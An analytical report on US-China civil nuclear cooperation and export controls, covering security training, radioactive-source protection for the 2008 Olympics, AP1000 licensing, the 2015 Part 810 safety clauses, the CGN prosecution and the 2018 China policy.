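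Brooks said the work had improved some facilities, but he thought the training mattered more. The Energy Department followed it with workshops on finding a site's weak points and dealing with dishonest employees. The department also helped China train inspectors of nuclear material, finishing with a course in Beijing in May 2010. These efforts could have spread good practice well beyond one institute, but there is little public evidence of how much they did.

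### Radioactive sources and the Olympics

Hospitals, factories and research centres use strongly radioactive materials such as cobalt-60 to treat cancer and sterilize goods. A terrorist could use ordinary explosives to scatter cobalt-60, making a "dirty bomb", although the material cannot produce a nuclear explosion. In November 2006 the US and Chinese governments agreed to secure radioactive materials near the venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, after looking at what the United States and the IAEA had done for the 2004 Athens games.

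*U.S. China Radiological Security Cooperation in Preparation for the 2008 Beijing Olympic Games* (Chong, Zhu and colleagues) describes the work of two groups. One, led by Sandia and the China Institute of Atomic Energy, protected radioactive sources that were staying in place. Its members agreed on what kind of attacker a site should be able to withstand, modelled an attack, looked for weaknesses and wrote a plan for each building. Typical improvements were infrared sensors, panic alarms, and switches that detect an opened door or window. The other group, led by Los Alamos and China's environmental protection agency, collected unused sources and sent them to secure storage. In a pilot project in Beijing, it removed 285 sources from nine facilities, including an abandoned hospital that still had the radioactive head of a cancer-treatment machine.

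In September 2007 the governments extended the project to Tianjin and Qingdao and to commercial sites. By the time of the games they had improved protection at 11 facilities on eight sites, which together held more than 7 million curies of radioactive material. They had also removed unused radioactive sources totalling more than 32,000 curies from 22 sites.

This is the best-documented improvement of the period, though the Americans were not responsible for all of it. In June 2007 China's Ministry of Public Security issued its own security rules for such facilities, and two of the Beijing sites were already installing equipment to comply when the joint team arrived. The rules also made other sites more willing to take part. Chong and colleagues, who worked for the agencies and laboratories involved, called the improvement substantial. They counted what the teams installed and removed, but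 gave no test results showing how well the new systems worked.

Sensitive information probably went mainly to the Americans, who learned where Chinese sites were weak. China evidently found this acceptable. *U.S.-China Radiological Source Security Project* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2009) explains that the two governments began extending the work to other provinces after the games.

### The Center of Excellence

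In January 2011 the two governments signed a memorandum to create a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in Beijing, where China could train its own and its neighbours' guards, inspectors and managers. Construction began in December 2013, and the center opened on 18 March 2016. The head of the China Atomic Energy Authority said it could train about 2,000 people a year, according to China-US Focus' *China-U.S. Nuclear Security Center Starts Operation* (2016).

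Both governments paid for the center, but the U.S. Department of Energy (2016) gave no dollar figure for either share when it announced the center's opening. Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues (2016) report in *An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority* that a Chinese state body was responsible for building, running and maintaining it. The United States provided instruments for measuring nuclear material, certified samples to go with them, and help with courses. The site has a firing range and a mock nuclear processing plant where trainees can practise.

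Four American laboratories (Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Sandia) and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency contributed. Sandia advised on protecting the mock plant. Sandia's *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs* explains the method used, in which designers work out how long intruders would need to reach the material and how long guards would need to stop them, then add barriers and sensors until the guards can get there first.

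Pregenzer, a senior scientist at Sandia, pointed out in 2011 that the same method would work at a warhead storage site, and suggested that the two countries also use the center to exchange ideas about protecting weapons. Most American officials would have welcomed this obvious military use, because a stolen Chinese warhead would threaten everyone. An exporter can share a dual-use technology much more easily when it approves of both uses.

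By the time the center opened, the Energy Department had supported more than 50 training courses and technical exchanges with China on nuclear security. Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group, reports that American and Chinese experts were still meeting there in July 2026. Outsiders cannot tell from this record how well an ordinary Chinese site would handle an attempted theft.

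### Removing weapons-grade fuel from research reactors

China had built small research reactors for several other countries that ran on highly enriched uranium suitable for a bomb. The US and Chinese governments worked together to convert them to low-enriched fuel, which can't be used in a weapon without further enrichment. Ghana's reactor was converted in 2017 after a ten-year effort. 1619 Education describes the physicist Li Yiguo, from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, leading the final tests beside the reactor pool. Nigeria's followed in 2018.

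The Americans needed Chinese know-how in these projects because China had designed the reactors. The results are also easier to check than those of a training course, because the test is whether the weapons-grade fuel has left the core. The work was part of a government nonproliferation effort and involved no reactor sale, so the national laboratories, at least, probably didn't need a commercial licence.

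### Cooperation between regulators

The NRC's work with China began before any of these projects. In October 1981 it signed a nuclear safety protocol with its Chinese counterparts under the two governments' 1979 science and technology agreement, and the two sides repeatedly renewed the protocol. Pan writes that the United States helped China build its civilian safety regulator nearly from scratch. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the NRC and the national laboratories, and some later took senior posts at home.

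Cooperation increased when China decided to buy American reactors. The governments signed a memorandum on the sale on 16 December 2006, and the next day China's National Nuclear Safety Administration asked the NRC for help. According to *Dunn Lee and Holahan Trip Report* (Dunn Lee, 2007), the Chinese agency wanted all the NRC's documents on the design, its computer codes for simulating accidents, comments on China's own safety reviews, training, and help with inspections.

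Janice Dunn Lee, who ran the NRC's international office, and her staff sorted these requests by sensitivity. Her *Proposed Plan for Cooperation with China on the AP1000* (2007) called for the NRC to hand over public documents first and consider others case by case. The Chinese regulator would have to ask Westinghouse for the company's trade secrets. Other parts of the government would have to review requests for computer codes. The codes dealing with nuclear fuel were the most sensitive and would probably need agreement from the Energy and State Departments. Most of the early help therefore needed no licence, because it used public information, and the most sensitive requests went to officials who could refuse them.

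The NRC planned its first training course in China for summer 2007, but the Chinese regulator did not join the American programmes for sharing accident codes until 2009, according to Tappert (2010), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission – China Cooperation on New Nuclear Construction*.

The NRC also expected to gain from the arrangement. It had received no applications for new American reactors between 1979 and 2007, and China was going to build this design first. Dunn Lee thought inspections would benefit the NRC most, because its staff could practise on Chinese construction before inspecting reactors in the United States. Another memorandum in May 2010 added exchanges of inspectors, with each agency paying its own costs.

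This cooperation taught Chinese officials a lot about how Americans regulate reactors, but it is harder to show that the plants became safer. Tappert, an NRC official, noted that China's review of the design relied on the NRC's work. He also thought it unclear how China would carry out the inspections and tests that its licences required. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, China inspected its 11 operating reactors and 26 more under construction. Nakano (2014) told a congressional commission that the inspectors found shortfalls in 16 areas, mainly in emergency backup systems, flood prevention and earthquake safety. These problems remained after 30 years of American advice, but China had stopped approving new reactors and searched for the problems, and its next five-year plan included many of them.

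### Licensing the AP1000 sale

China chose the AP1000, a new Westinghouse design. A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and most older plants need powered pumps to carry that heat away. The AP1000 instead uses "passive" systems that rely on gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of water, so it can cope much better with a loss of power. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) repeats an estimate from Westinghouse, the seller, that the risk of core damage was 1 percent of that at existing plants.

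The sale needed all the main legal instruments governing American nuclear exports. A 123 agreement signed in 1985 had been in force since 1998. The Energy Department had approved at least one Part 810 transfer to China by May 2000, when the chairman of the NRC (2000) wrote to the Energy Secretary about a newspaper report on it. But some companies could not use their authorizations because the Chinese government had not given the required promises. The two governments settled this after three years of talks, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *US-China Statement of Intent on Nuclear Technology Exchange Safeguards, September 16* (2003) announced the result. China would promise, where American rules required it, to use a technology only for peaceful purposes and not to pass it to another country without American consent. The department would also extend an authorization about to expire if a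 Chinese contract needed more time.

Westinghouse then got its permissions quickly. In February 2005 the NRC (2005) issued licences to export reactor equipment and fuel, and by May the company had its Part 810 authorization. In the memorandum of December 2006 the US government confirmed that it had authorized the technology and saw no obstacle to the exports. In July 2007 Westinghouse and its partner signed the contracts for four reactors, with an announced value of $8 billion.

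The government was not neutral about the sale. It was paying half the $436 million cost of completing the design, according to *U.S.-Chinese Agreement Provides Path to Further Expansion of Nuclear Energy in China* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2006), and several cabinet members had supported the bid. Brooks, whose agency ran Part 810, promoted the sale during the week of the 2005 security demonstration, telling Fu (*US to transfer nuclear reactor tech to China*, 2005) that there was no reason to keep reactor technology from a country like China.

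Officials praised the reactor as safer than existing ones, but the export licence did not depend on its safety. When Westinghouse asked in 2007 to move two of the reactors to a different site, the NRC noted in *Application To Amend a License To Export a Utilization Facility* (2007) that it does not evaluate health, safety or environmental effects in the country receiving a reactor. China got a safer reactor because it chose one, and cooperation between regulators helped it understand the design.

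### Safety knowledge inside a commercial deal

The contracts also included a technology transfer so that Chinese companies could eventually build the reactors themselves. By November 2010 Westinghouse had handed over 75,000 documents, according to a *Financial Times* report discussed in Atomic Insights' *Westinghouse Sold AP1000 Technology Developed With American Taxpayer Assistance to China* (2010). A regulator could not have shared as much, because many of the details belonged to Westinghouse. China's payments gave the company a reason to share them.

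The documents that show how cooling water reaches the core in an accident also show how to build the plant, so the deal was an efficient way to spread safety knowledge but costly for American industry. Westinghouse kept its intellectual property and limited what China could do with the AP1000 itself. World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse words on tech transfer* (2007) quotes one of the company's executives as saying, "They can't take our design and promote it". But the contract let China develop a larger version and sell it abroad, provided it complied with American export controls and paid for any Westinghouse technology it used. The Congressional Research Service noted that few people thought China had a reactor that could compete in world markets without Westinghouse's technology.

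The United States got some knowledge back. Pan reports that lessons from the Chinese plants informed the construction of two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, though that project still ran tens of billions of dollars over budget. China now operates more AP1000s than any other country.

The clearest evidence of a leak comes from the AP1000 deal. According to the US Justice Department, Chinese hackers broke into Westinghouse while the company was negotiating the lawful transfer, and stole technology and inside information. The security projects have no comparable case on the public record, perhaps because they offered much less worth stealing. The hacking shows that a lawful transfer doesn't stop the buyer's country from also stealing technology, but it doesn't show that the licensed transfer made the theft easier. Some in Washington also worried that the AP1000's unusual sealed pumps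 could help China build better submarines. China had promised to use the technology only for peaceful purposes, but the United States had no reliable way to check what Chinese naval engineers learned from it.

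## The 2015 rule and its path for safety assistance

Most American help with Chinese nuclear security came through agreements between governments, and the safety knowledge in the AP1000 came with a multibillion-dollar sale. An American firm that only wants to help a Chinese plant avoid accidents has no such agreement or sale to rely on. It has to work through Part 810, which since at least 2000 has had a shorter route for safety assistance than for other transfers to China.

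The Department of Energy rewrote Part 810 in February 2015, more than three years after its first proposal. The old rule listed 73 countries for which reactor know-how needed a specific authorization, while the new one lists the destinations that don't need one. This changed the status of dozens of countries, but transfers to China needed a specific authorization under both rules. For anyone working with China, the changes to the safety clauses mattered more.

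### The old and new safety clauses

The Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 810* shows the two versions of the rule side by side. The department calls the old text the 1986 version, but that text includes amendments from 1993 and 2000, so the safety clauses may not all date from 1986.

| | Old rule, as last amended in 2000 | Rule since March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Where emergency help is allowed | No limit to particular facilities | Facilities that are under safeguards or licensed by the NRC |
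| Conditions for emergency help | The department has advance notice and does not object | The department has advance written notice, does not object within 48 hours, and sees no other way to meet the emergency |
| Where operational safety help is allowed | Existing civilian power plants in the listed countries | Existing civilian reactors under safeguards |
| Meaning of operational safety | Running a reactor so as to prevent accidents and limit exposure to radiation | Running it in line with national or widely accepted international standards for doing so |
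| The department's answer on operational safety | Written approval, with news of the request's status within 30 days | Written approval within 45 days |

The new definition of operational safety covers research reactors as well as power plants, which is its clearest gain over the old one. In its 2016 guidance, the Department of Energy described the new definition as broader, but apart from this change, it is hard to see why from the text. Both definitions have the same four aims, such as preventing an uncontrolled chain reaction, and the new one adds that the help must serve a recognized standard. The new definition also leaves out help to "prevent, reduce, or correct a danger" to people living near a plant, which the old one covered.

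For China, the new safeguards condition probably outweighs that gain. Before 2015, an American firm could use the short route to advise any existing civilian power plant in China. Now the reactor must be under safeguards. If a Chinese reactor outside safeguards were close to a meltdown, the firm could not rely on the emergency clause, although the fallout would be just as dangerous. The US government could still help, because Part 810 does not apply to the Energy Department itself or to work that the NRC sponsors.

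### What the industry asked for

Twenty-six organizations commented on the department's 2013 proposal. The French reactor builder AREVA, a group of American utilities, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, supported the safety clauses. The utilities and the institute also wanted the clauses to go further.

Their main request concerned new plants. Part 810's clause on safety help to foreign reactors covers only existing ones, while a separate clause for nuclear facilities in the United States covers existing, proposed and new ones. The US clause matters when foreign experts learn something while reviewing an American plant. The commenters asked for a single clause covering both foreign and US facilities. The utilities argued that the design stage is the best time to build in the latest safety technology and the experience of American operators.

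The Department of Energy refused. It saw only a minor risk in what foreign reviewers might learn at an American plant, but thought that giving information during the design and construction of a new foreign facility was much riskier. This is reasonable, because safety advice at the design stage is hard to distinguish from help with designing a reactor. But the limit excluded the many reactors China was then building, and a flaw costs much less to fix in the design than after construction.

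The utilities and the institute also proposed a wider definition of operational safety. The department rejected it because it would have covered services that improve a reactor's design or efficiency. The cited standard helps staff enforce this limit, because a firm can call almost any improvement a safety measure but will find it harder to cite a safety standard that requires one such as faster refueling.

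ERIN Engineering, a consulting firm, argued that Part 810 did not cover probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how likely different chains of failures are to damage a reactor. Its reasons were that the method is public and that the work does not teach anyone to design a reactor or run it more efficiently. The department said it agreed, but it classed the studies as operational safety, which means they are covered and need its written approval.

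The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to limiting emergency help to cases where nothing else would work, because a company might have to spend the first hours of an accident proving that nobody else could help. The department kept the condition but added the words "in DOE's assessment", so that officials make the judgement rather than the company.

Several companies also wanted a fast route for ordinary reactor technology going to countries such as China. The department declined, saying it would deal with delays through a separate programme to improve its procedures. Safety therefore remained one of the few grounds for avoiding the full review.

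### Forty-eight hours or 45 days

eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* shows that the 2015 wording was still in force in June 2026. The emergency clause requires a current or imminent radiological emergency that seriously threatens people outside the site, so a danger to the plant's workers alone is not enough. The firm notifies the department in writing and may go ahead if it hears no objection within 48 hours.

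Two days is a long time in a reactor accident. At Fukushima, fuel in the first reactor began to melt within hours of the loss of power. The department can presumably consent sooner, and it told the Nuclear Energy Institute that it wanted to be able to let help begin before the paperwork was done. But the clause does not guarantee anything faster than two days.

A firm offering operational safety assistance sends its notice to a dedicated email address. It must supply everything required in an application for specific authorization, and also name the national or international safety standards the assistance will serve. The work can begin only if the department approves it in writing within 45 days.

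The department's silence does not give the firm permission. The Nuclear Energy Institute had suggested that, for work already under way when the rules changed, a lack of objection should count as acceptance. The Department of Energy replied that missing a deadline could not count as a finding that a transfer was harmless. Silence does count as consent under the emergency clause, but there the Secretary had made that finding in advance. The 45-day deadline is weaker than it looks because the regulation gives the firm no remedy if the department misses it.

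This arrangement is called a general authorization because the Secretary finds once that a whole class of activity is not inimical to American interests, without analysing each transaction or getting promises from each foreign government. A request under the safety clause therefore doesn't need the Secretary's signature or a letter from Beijing. But staff still examine each proposal and can refuse it, so for the exporter it works like a licence with a shorter wait. The department calls it a "fast track".

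*Part 810 Reform* (2019), a study by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, says that approval is expected, given the kind of work and the safeguards on the reactor. It recommended similar routes for other transfers, with a company free to go ahead if the department had not replied after, say, 45 days. The study presents the operational safety clause as its model, but the proposal is closer to the emergency clause, because only that clause allows work to start if the department does not reply.

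The rule also has a drafting flaw. Its general authorizations exclude any "assistance described in § 810.7", which includes any reactor assistance to a country that is not on the approved list. Read literally, this would cancel the safety clause for China and every other country that needs it. The department plainly does not read the exclusion this way, because it told ERIN that risk assessments are generally authorized for destinations that normally need a specific authorization. A cautious company could ask for confirmation, but unless the Secretary authorizes otherwise in writing, only a written interpretation from the department's General Counsel is binding.

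Companies' reports on generally authorized work are confidential, so the public does not know how often they have used the fast track for China. Data that the department released to the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, show 464 entries for general authorizations in just over nine months of 2016 and 2017. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the seven countries with the most entries were the United Arab Emirates, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Mexico and South Korea. China's absence from that list suggests that companies did not use the fast track heavily for work there, but the published totals do not separate safety work from ordinary trade.

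### Which Chinese reactors are safeguarded

The operational safety clause requires the country to have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA "or an equivalent voluntary offer". China meets this condition because it has a voluntary offer. The reactor must also be "safeguarded", but Part 810 does not define this word or list the Chinese reactors that qualify.

In most countries it is easy to tell whether a reactor is safeguarded, because IAEA safeguards cover all of the country's nuclear material. In China, the IAEA chooses which facilities to inspect from those that the government has offered. A Chinese reactor that the IAEA has chosen is clearly safeguarded, and one that China has never offered is clearly not. If China has offered a reactor but the IAEA has not chosen it, its status is unclear, because inspectors have the right to visit but do not.

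The second reading fits the purpose of the law better. Section 57b is about plutonium and enriched uranium, and only actual inspections show that the material in a reactor stays in civilian use. But the IAEA has little reason to spend much of its budget on inspecting a country that already has nuclear weapons, so few Chinese reactors might qualify for the fast track under this reading. Which reactors the IAEA inspects also has nothing to do with which ones most need safety advice. An American firm can't assume that a Chinese power station qualifies just because it is civilian, and would need to ask the department about the particular reactor.

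### The wait for a specific authorization

When the fast track is not available, the firm needs a specific authorization. The Secretary decides on that particular transfer after the usual consultations with other agencies, and the State Department can block it by withholding its agreement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also reviews applications involving China or Russia.

The State Department will not agree to an authorization until it has written assurances from the Chinese government. The US embassy in Beijing sends the request to the responsible ministry or regulator. China agreed in 2003 to give these assurances, but Washington cannot predict when they will arrive. Before 2005, the Secretary could sign an authorization that would take effect once they did. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wanted to return to this practice, which would at least tell companies earlier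 whether Washington had approved. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked for a deadline in the 2015 rule, but the department replied that if a foreign government missed the deadline, the department would have to reject the application and make the company start again.

Part of the delay arose in Washington. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied all 89 specific authorizations granted from 2008 to 2013. Its report, *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), found that the department missed its 30-day target for initial review in 80 cases and its 30-day target for review by other agencies in 85. The final stage usually took longest and had no overall target.

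The processing time for approved applications then fell by nearly half in four years, according to the Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2020). In fiscal year 2019 the department approved 24 applications, taking nine months on average once it had all the necessary information from the applicant. The average would have been six months without three applications for China, which had been on hold until the government issued its new China policy in October 2018.

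These averages imply that the three Chinese applications took about two and a half years each. All 24 cases, at nine months each, total 216 months. The other 21, at six months each, total 126, which leaves 90 months for the three Chinese cases. Because the published averages are rounded, the true average for the three could be several months higher or lower. A policy review delayed all three, so this estimate doesn't show how long an ordinary Chinese application takes. The delay does show that an application can stall for reasons unrelated to its merits.

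The Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2021) reports that the 15 applications approved in fiscal year 2020 again took an average of nine months. However, the pandemic badly delayed the intelligence review, which staff needed to finish work on applications for China and Russia. The Secretary denied four applications that year, and companies withdrew ten. Some of those companies may have expected a refusal, while others may have lost the contract.

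The government can move faster when it wants to. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* describes how the department enabled American companies to answer a Saudi request for information within 45 days. Saudi Arabia was a potential reactor customer, and the US government wanted American companies to compete. A small safety contract in China lacks that government support but needs the same signature as a reactor sale. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance thought the Secretary was wasting time by approving minor work, such as operational advice to existing reactors under safeguards. That example suggests that even some work suited to the fast track was reaching the Secretary.

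In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced reactors that set a 30-day target for decisions on these applications. According to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Mini-Nukes for Bases to Outpace Rivals*, the 30 days start once the application and the required analysis are complete, and exclude waits for the State Department's agreement or for foreign assurances. The Energy Department had said that waiting for assurances was the main cause of delay, so it could meet the new target even if a Chinese application still took most of a year.

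### What Congress hears about China

Section 3136 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2016, which Congress passed later in 2015, requires the intelligence review and the 14-day notice to Congress about protected technologies going to China or Russia. The waiver for an imminent radiological hazard keeps the 14-day wait from making the 48-hour emergency clause useless. Section 3136 also sets a 90-day reporting duty for transfers to these countries.

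A third duty is an annual report to Congress on transfers to all foreign countries. The Secretary must report how many applications the department received and granted, how long each was under review, whether the Secretary delegated any of the decisions, and what the department has done to speed up its reviews. The report for fiscal year 2020 gives total approvals and denials but does not break them down by country. It shows that Chinese applications were delayed, but not how many there were or whether any of them would have made a reactor safer. It also does not show how many of the generally authorized activities concerned safety.

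The notice adds only fourteen days to a review that takes nine months, and its larger effect is probably on how officials behave beforehand. After the Cox Report, an official who approves a transfer to China has good reason to consider how it would look to a hostile committee. The harm from a safety transfer that never took place is much less likely to come up at a hearing.

### An offer of accident procedures

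Suppose an American engineering firm offers a Chinese power station a set of procedures for a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water that cools the core escapes. The procedures specify which pumps the operators should start, which valves they should open, and which readings require a different response. Part 810 covers these procedures because they deal with the primary coolant.

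The firm may not need permission. It can send the station anything the NRC has already published. If it offers only instructions for restarting the backup diesel generators, Part 810 does not apply, though Commerce Department rules may. But the station probably wants procedures written for its own reactor, and these will draw on the firm's unpublished knowledge.

The firm should then try the 45-day route. The reactor is already running, and the department confirms that it counts as safeguarded. The firm describes the work and cites the Chinese regulations and IAEA standards on accident procedures that it will help the station meet. The same request can include training the operators and supplying software to simulate the accident, because the definition of operational safety includes both. If the department approves in writing on day 40, the firm can start.

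The firm should also get the station to agree not to pass the procedures on without the department's approval. In the usual 30-day report on generally authorized work, the firm must confirm that it has this agreement. The department's 2016 guidance does not list the safety clauses among the activities that need this report, but filing one takes little effort. The promise comes from a company rather than the Chinese government, which is one reason the fast track is faster, but it also offers less protection if the station breaks the agreement.

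Suppose a pipe breaks while the request is still pending, and radiation threatens a nearby town. The firm can switch to the emergency clause and send its procedures if the department does not object within 48 hours. But the procedures may not help much by then, because operators need to have practised them before an accident. The 45-day route is therefore more useful than the emergency one, even though the latter sounds more generous.

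Several changes to the offer would send the firm to the Secretary for a specific authorization:

- The reactor is still under construction. Its operators need accident procedures before they load the first fuel, but the fast track covers only existing reactors.
- China has not offered the reactor for safeguards.
- The firm adds advice on getting more power from the core. It could avoid the problem by splitting the contract and sending only the safety work through the fast track.
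- The customer is a Chinese design institute that wants to use the procedures for its next reactor. The department would probably see this as help with a new design.
- The firm cannot name a standard that the procedures would help the station to meet.

If a Chinese engineer in the firm's American office helps to write the procedures, giving that engineer the reactor data is a deemed export. The firm would need a specific authorization unless one of the exceptions for foreign staff applies. Beijing does not have to give an assurance in this case, but the engineer signs a statement promising not to use the technology for nuclear explosives or any military purpose.

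Once the offer goes to the Secretary, reviewers will ask how much the procedures add to what China can already do and whether it could get them elsewhere. The firm has a stronger case if the procedures are ordinary, since China could probably buy similar ones from France or Russia, than if they are unusually good and would do the most for safety. Reviewers must also consider whether China has accepted safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, which it has not. Since 2018 they have started from a presumption that depends on the technology and the customer. If everything goes well, the firm might have its answer in about nine months, and the station's operators would have to rely on their existing procedures until then.

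## The 2018 China policy and what followed

The presumptions that officials now apply to Chinese applications grew partly out of a criminal case. In April 2016 a federal grand jury in Tennessee indicted China General Nuclear Power Group (CGN), a state-owned company that builds and runs reactors, for obtaining American technical help without the Energy Secretary's authorization. The grand jury also indicted Szuhsiung Ho, an American engineer and senior adviser to CGN, and the small company Ho ran from his home in Delaware.

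### The case against CGN

Prosecutors alleged that the conspiracy began in 1997. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International*, CGN wanted help with a small modular reactor (SMR, a reactor small enough for a factory to make much of it in sections), a new fuel assembly, a system of detectors inside the reactor core, and tests of its computer codes. Ho recruited American engineers, arranged their trips to China and paid them. In December 2009 he asked one engineer to help him find more people but to keep quiet about it, to avoid alerting the engineer's employer.

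Some of this help looks a lot like safety work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) describes a manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, who estimated the risk of accidents. On a trip to China in November 2013, the manager gave CGN three reports by the Electric Power Research Institute, including one on predicting how collapsing bubbles wear away a plant's pipes. Ho later mailed the manager a cheque for $15,555.20, partly to pay for the trip. Another engineer helped CGN staff find bugs in codes that model how nuclear fuel behaves, and one of the staff wrote back that the engineer was "a real good teacher".

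Predicting pipe damage makes leaks less likely, and fixing bugs in a fuel code gives operators a better idea of their safety margins. But prosecutors said the help also let CGN design reactor parts sooner and spend less on research. Whether the engineers had safety or these other benefits in mind made no difference under section 57b, because nobody had authorized the work. One consultant suggested in 2009 that the group check for legal problems, but it never obtained permission.

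Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to an offence that carried up to ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Pleads Guilty to Violating the Atomic Energy Act*. The original charge, which included an intent to benefit China, carried up to life. In August 2017 a judge sentenced Ho to two years in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to the Department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*. CGN had not responded to the indictment by June 2019, so no court had tested the case against the company.

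American officials later described this as theft. In 2018 the U.S. Department of Energy announced that CGN was under indictment for conspiring to steal nuclear technology, although the charge was taking part in nuclear work without authorization. The description has some basis, because one engineer offered information that would not appear in a former employer's normal presentations. But Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, remarked in *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy* (2018) that some of the work might have been eligible for approval if CGN had applied. If anything, this makes CGN look worse, because a company that doesn't apply for a licence it might have received may not respect the conditions of one it gets.

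### Fears of military diversion

In 2017 the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, began a review of nuclear trade with China. The Energy, State, Defense and Commerce Departments took part, along with the NRC, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Applications waited during the review, and by its end nearly 30 requests under Part 810 were on hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018).

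The intelligence agencies had more influence because the 2015 law gave them a formal role in these decisions. An official told reporters that the law had brought more resources to the reviews, which then found more information about China. The Energy Department later said that this information and the CGN case had raised the risk above what was evident in 2015. Outsiders cannot judge how much of the new policy depends on this evidence, because the government did not publish it.

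Officials were mainly worried about the Chinese navy and the South China Sea. They thought China might put small reactors on disputed islands there, or on floating power stations, and might use civilian technology to improve the reactors in its submarines. A government assessment sent to Congress in 2015 had already raised the concern that China could copy the AP1000's sealed coolant pumps for naval use.

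These pumps have the motor inside the same sealed casing as the cooling water, so they don't need a seal around a turning shaft. This removes one way for a power station's reactor core to lose its coolant. A pump that does not leak is also very useful in a submarine, where the crew lives close to the reactor. Both benefits come from the same feature, so no licence condition could have given China the safety benefit without the military one.

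But by 2018, China had four AP1000s with these pumps, and refusing more parts would have done little to keep the design from its navy. This may be why the new policy restricted the AP1000 less than small reactors, where China still had more to learn.

### The October 2018 policy

The U.S. Department of Energy announced the results on 11 October 2018. Its *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* covers technology, equipment and nuclear material, and gives a starting point for each kind of export. The CAP1000 and CAP1400 are Chinese reactors based on the AP1000, and the Hualong One is a Chinese design that competes with American reactors for foreign customers. A clean end-user check is a government review that finds nothing against the recipient.

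| Export to China | Starting point | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or extensions to authorizations for technology transferred before 2018 | Approval | Clean end-user check; small light-water reactors and advanced reactors excluded |
| New technology for operational safety | Approval | Clean end-user check; technical analysis must show that the transfer applies to operational safety and benefits it |
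| New technology needed for the sale of a commercially available item | Approval | Clean end-user check |
| New technology transfers after 1 January 2018 | Denial | None stated |
| Technology for small light-water reactors, or for advanced reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant | Denial | None stated |
| Source code, and certain engineering and manufacturing techniques | Refusal | None stated |
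| Equipment for continuing AP1000 and CAP1000 projects, and common parts for the CAP1400 | Approval | Clean end-user check |
| Equipment for small pressurized-water reactors or advanced reactors | Approval | Clean end-user check; no technology beyond what installation and operation require |
| Equipment for direct competitors such as the Hualong One, and unique American parts for the CAP1400 | Denial | None stated |
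| Nuclear material | Approval | CGN excluded |
| Anything for CGN, its subsidiaries or related entities | Denial | Lasts until the US government is satisfied with how CGN has dealt with the indictment |

Either presumption can be overturned, but a presumption of denial is harder to overturn than a presumption of approval. The Energy Department told the Congressional Research Service that it could reverse a presumption of approval if it found the proliferation risk too great. To reverse a presumption of denial, the United States must be able to devise and enforce measures that reduce the risk enough. That test is hard to meet for know-how in China, because American officials have no reliable way to see how a Chinese engineer later uses it.

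For equipment and material, the presumptions are executive branch advice to the NRC, an independent agency that makes its own evaluation. Existing NRC licences remained valid, and officials expected the policy not to affect the vast majority of existing Part 810 authorizations. The policy also provides for case-by-case review of exports to recipients other than CGN. Reviewers weigh an export's risks against its economic and strategic benefits and can attach conditions.

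The line on operational safety gave safety a weight it does not have in the Atomic Energy Act. Since 2018, an exporter who can show a safety benefit for a Chinese reactor has had a presumption of approval, even if the work doesn't qualify for the 45-day route.

### Where the presumptions conflict

Taken literally, the policy sets conflicting presumptions for most offers of safety help. If an American firm wants to send new accident procedures to a Chinese power station, officials should presume denial because this is a new technology transfer after 1 January 2018, but they should also presume approval because the transfer is for operational safety.

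The sensible reading is that safety is an exception to the general rule. The cut-off date had passed more than nine months before the Energy Department announced the policy, so on any other reading the safety presumption could never have helped anyone. The department presumably reads the policy this way too, but did not say so. Three years later Strangis still listed the two presumptions on the same slide without explaining how they fit together.

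The policy is harder to interpret for small reactors. The drafters excluded them from the presumption of approval for extending older authorizations but not from the line on safety, which suggests that safety help for a small reactor could also be presumed approved. However, the presumption of denial covers all exports "related to" small light-water reactors. A cautious official would probably apply the denial, since these reactors were the main naval concern. Chinese engineers might then find it harder to get American advice on a new kind of reactor than on a familiar one.

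The refusal to export source code, the text from which programmers build a working program, also complicates safety work, because engineers do much of their safety analysis with software. An American firm could presumably still supply a finished program that simulates a broken pipe, provided it passed the other tests. But the Chinese users could not read the code to see how the program reached its answer, or properly adapt it to a different reactor. This protects the American software but reduces safety somewhat, since an operator should not rely blindly on a model written for another plant.

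The bar on CGN has no stated exception for safety. The Justice Department described CGN in 2016 as China's largest nuclear power company, so the bar affects a large part of the country's nuclear industry. People who live near a CGN reactor face the same danger whether or not the company answers the indictment in Tennessee. But an exception would have been easy to abuse. CGN had allegedly obtained reports on pipe damage and tests of reactor codes illegally, and it could have requested similar material as safety assistance. The bar also gives CGN a reason to answer the indictment, although it had evidently not done so in the first few years.

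### The leaking fuel at Taishan

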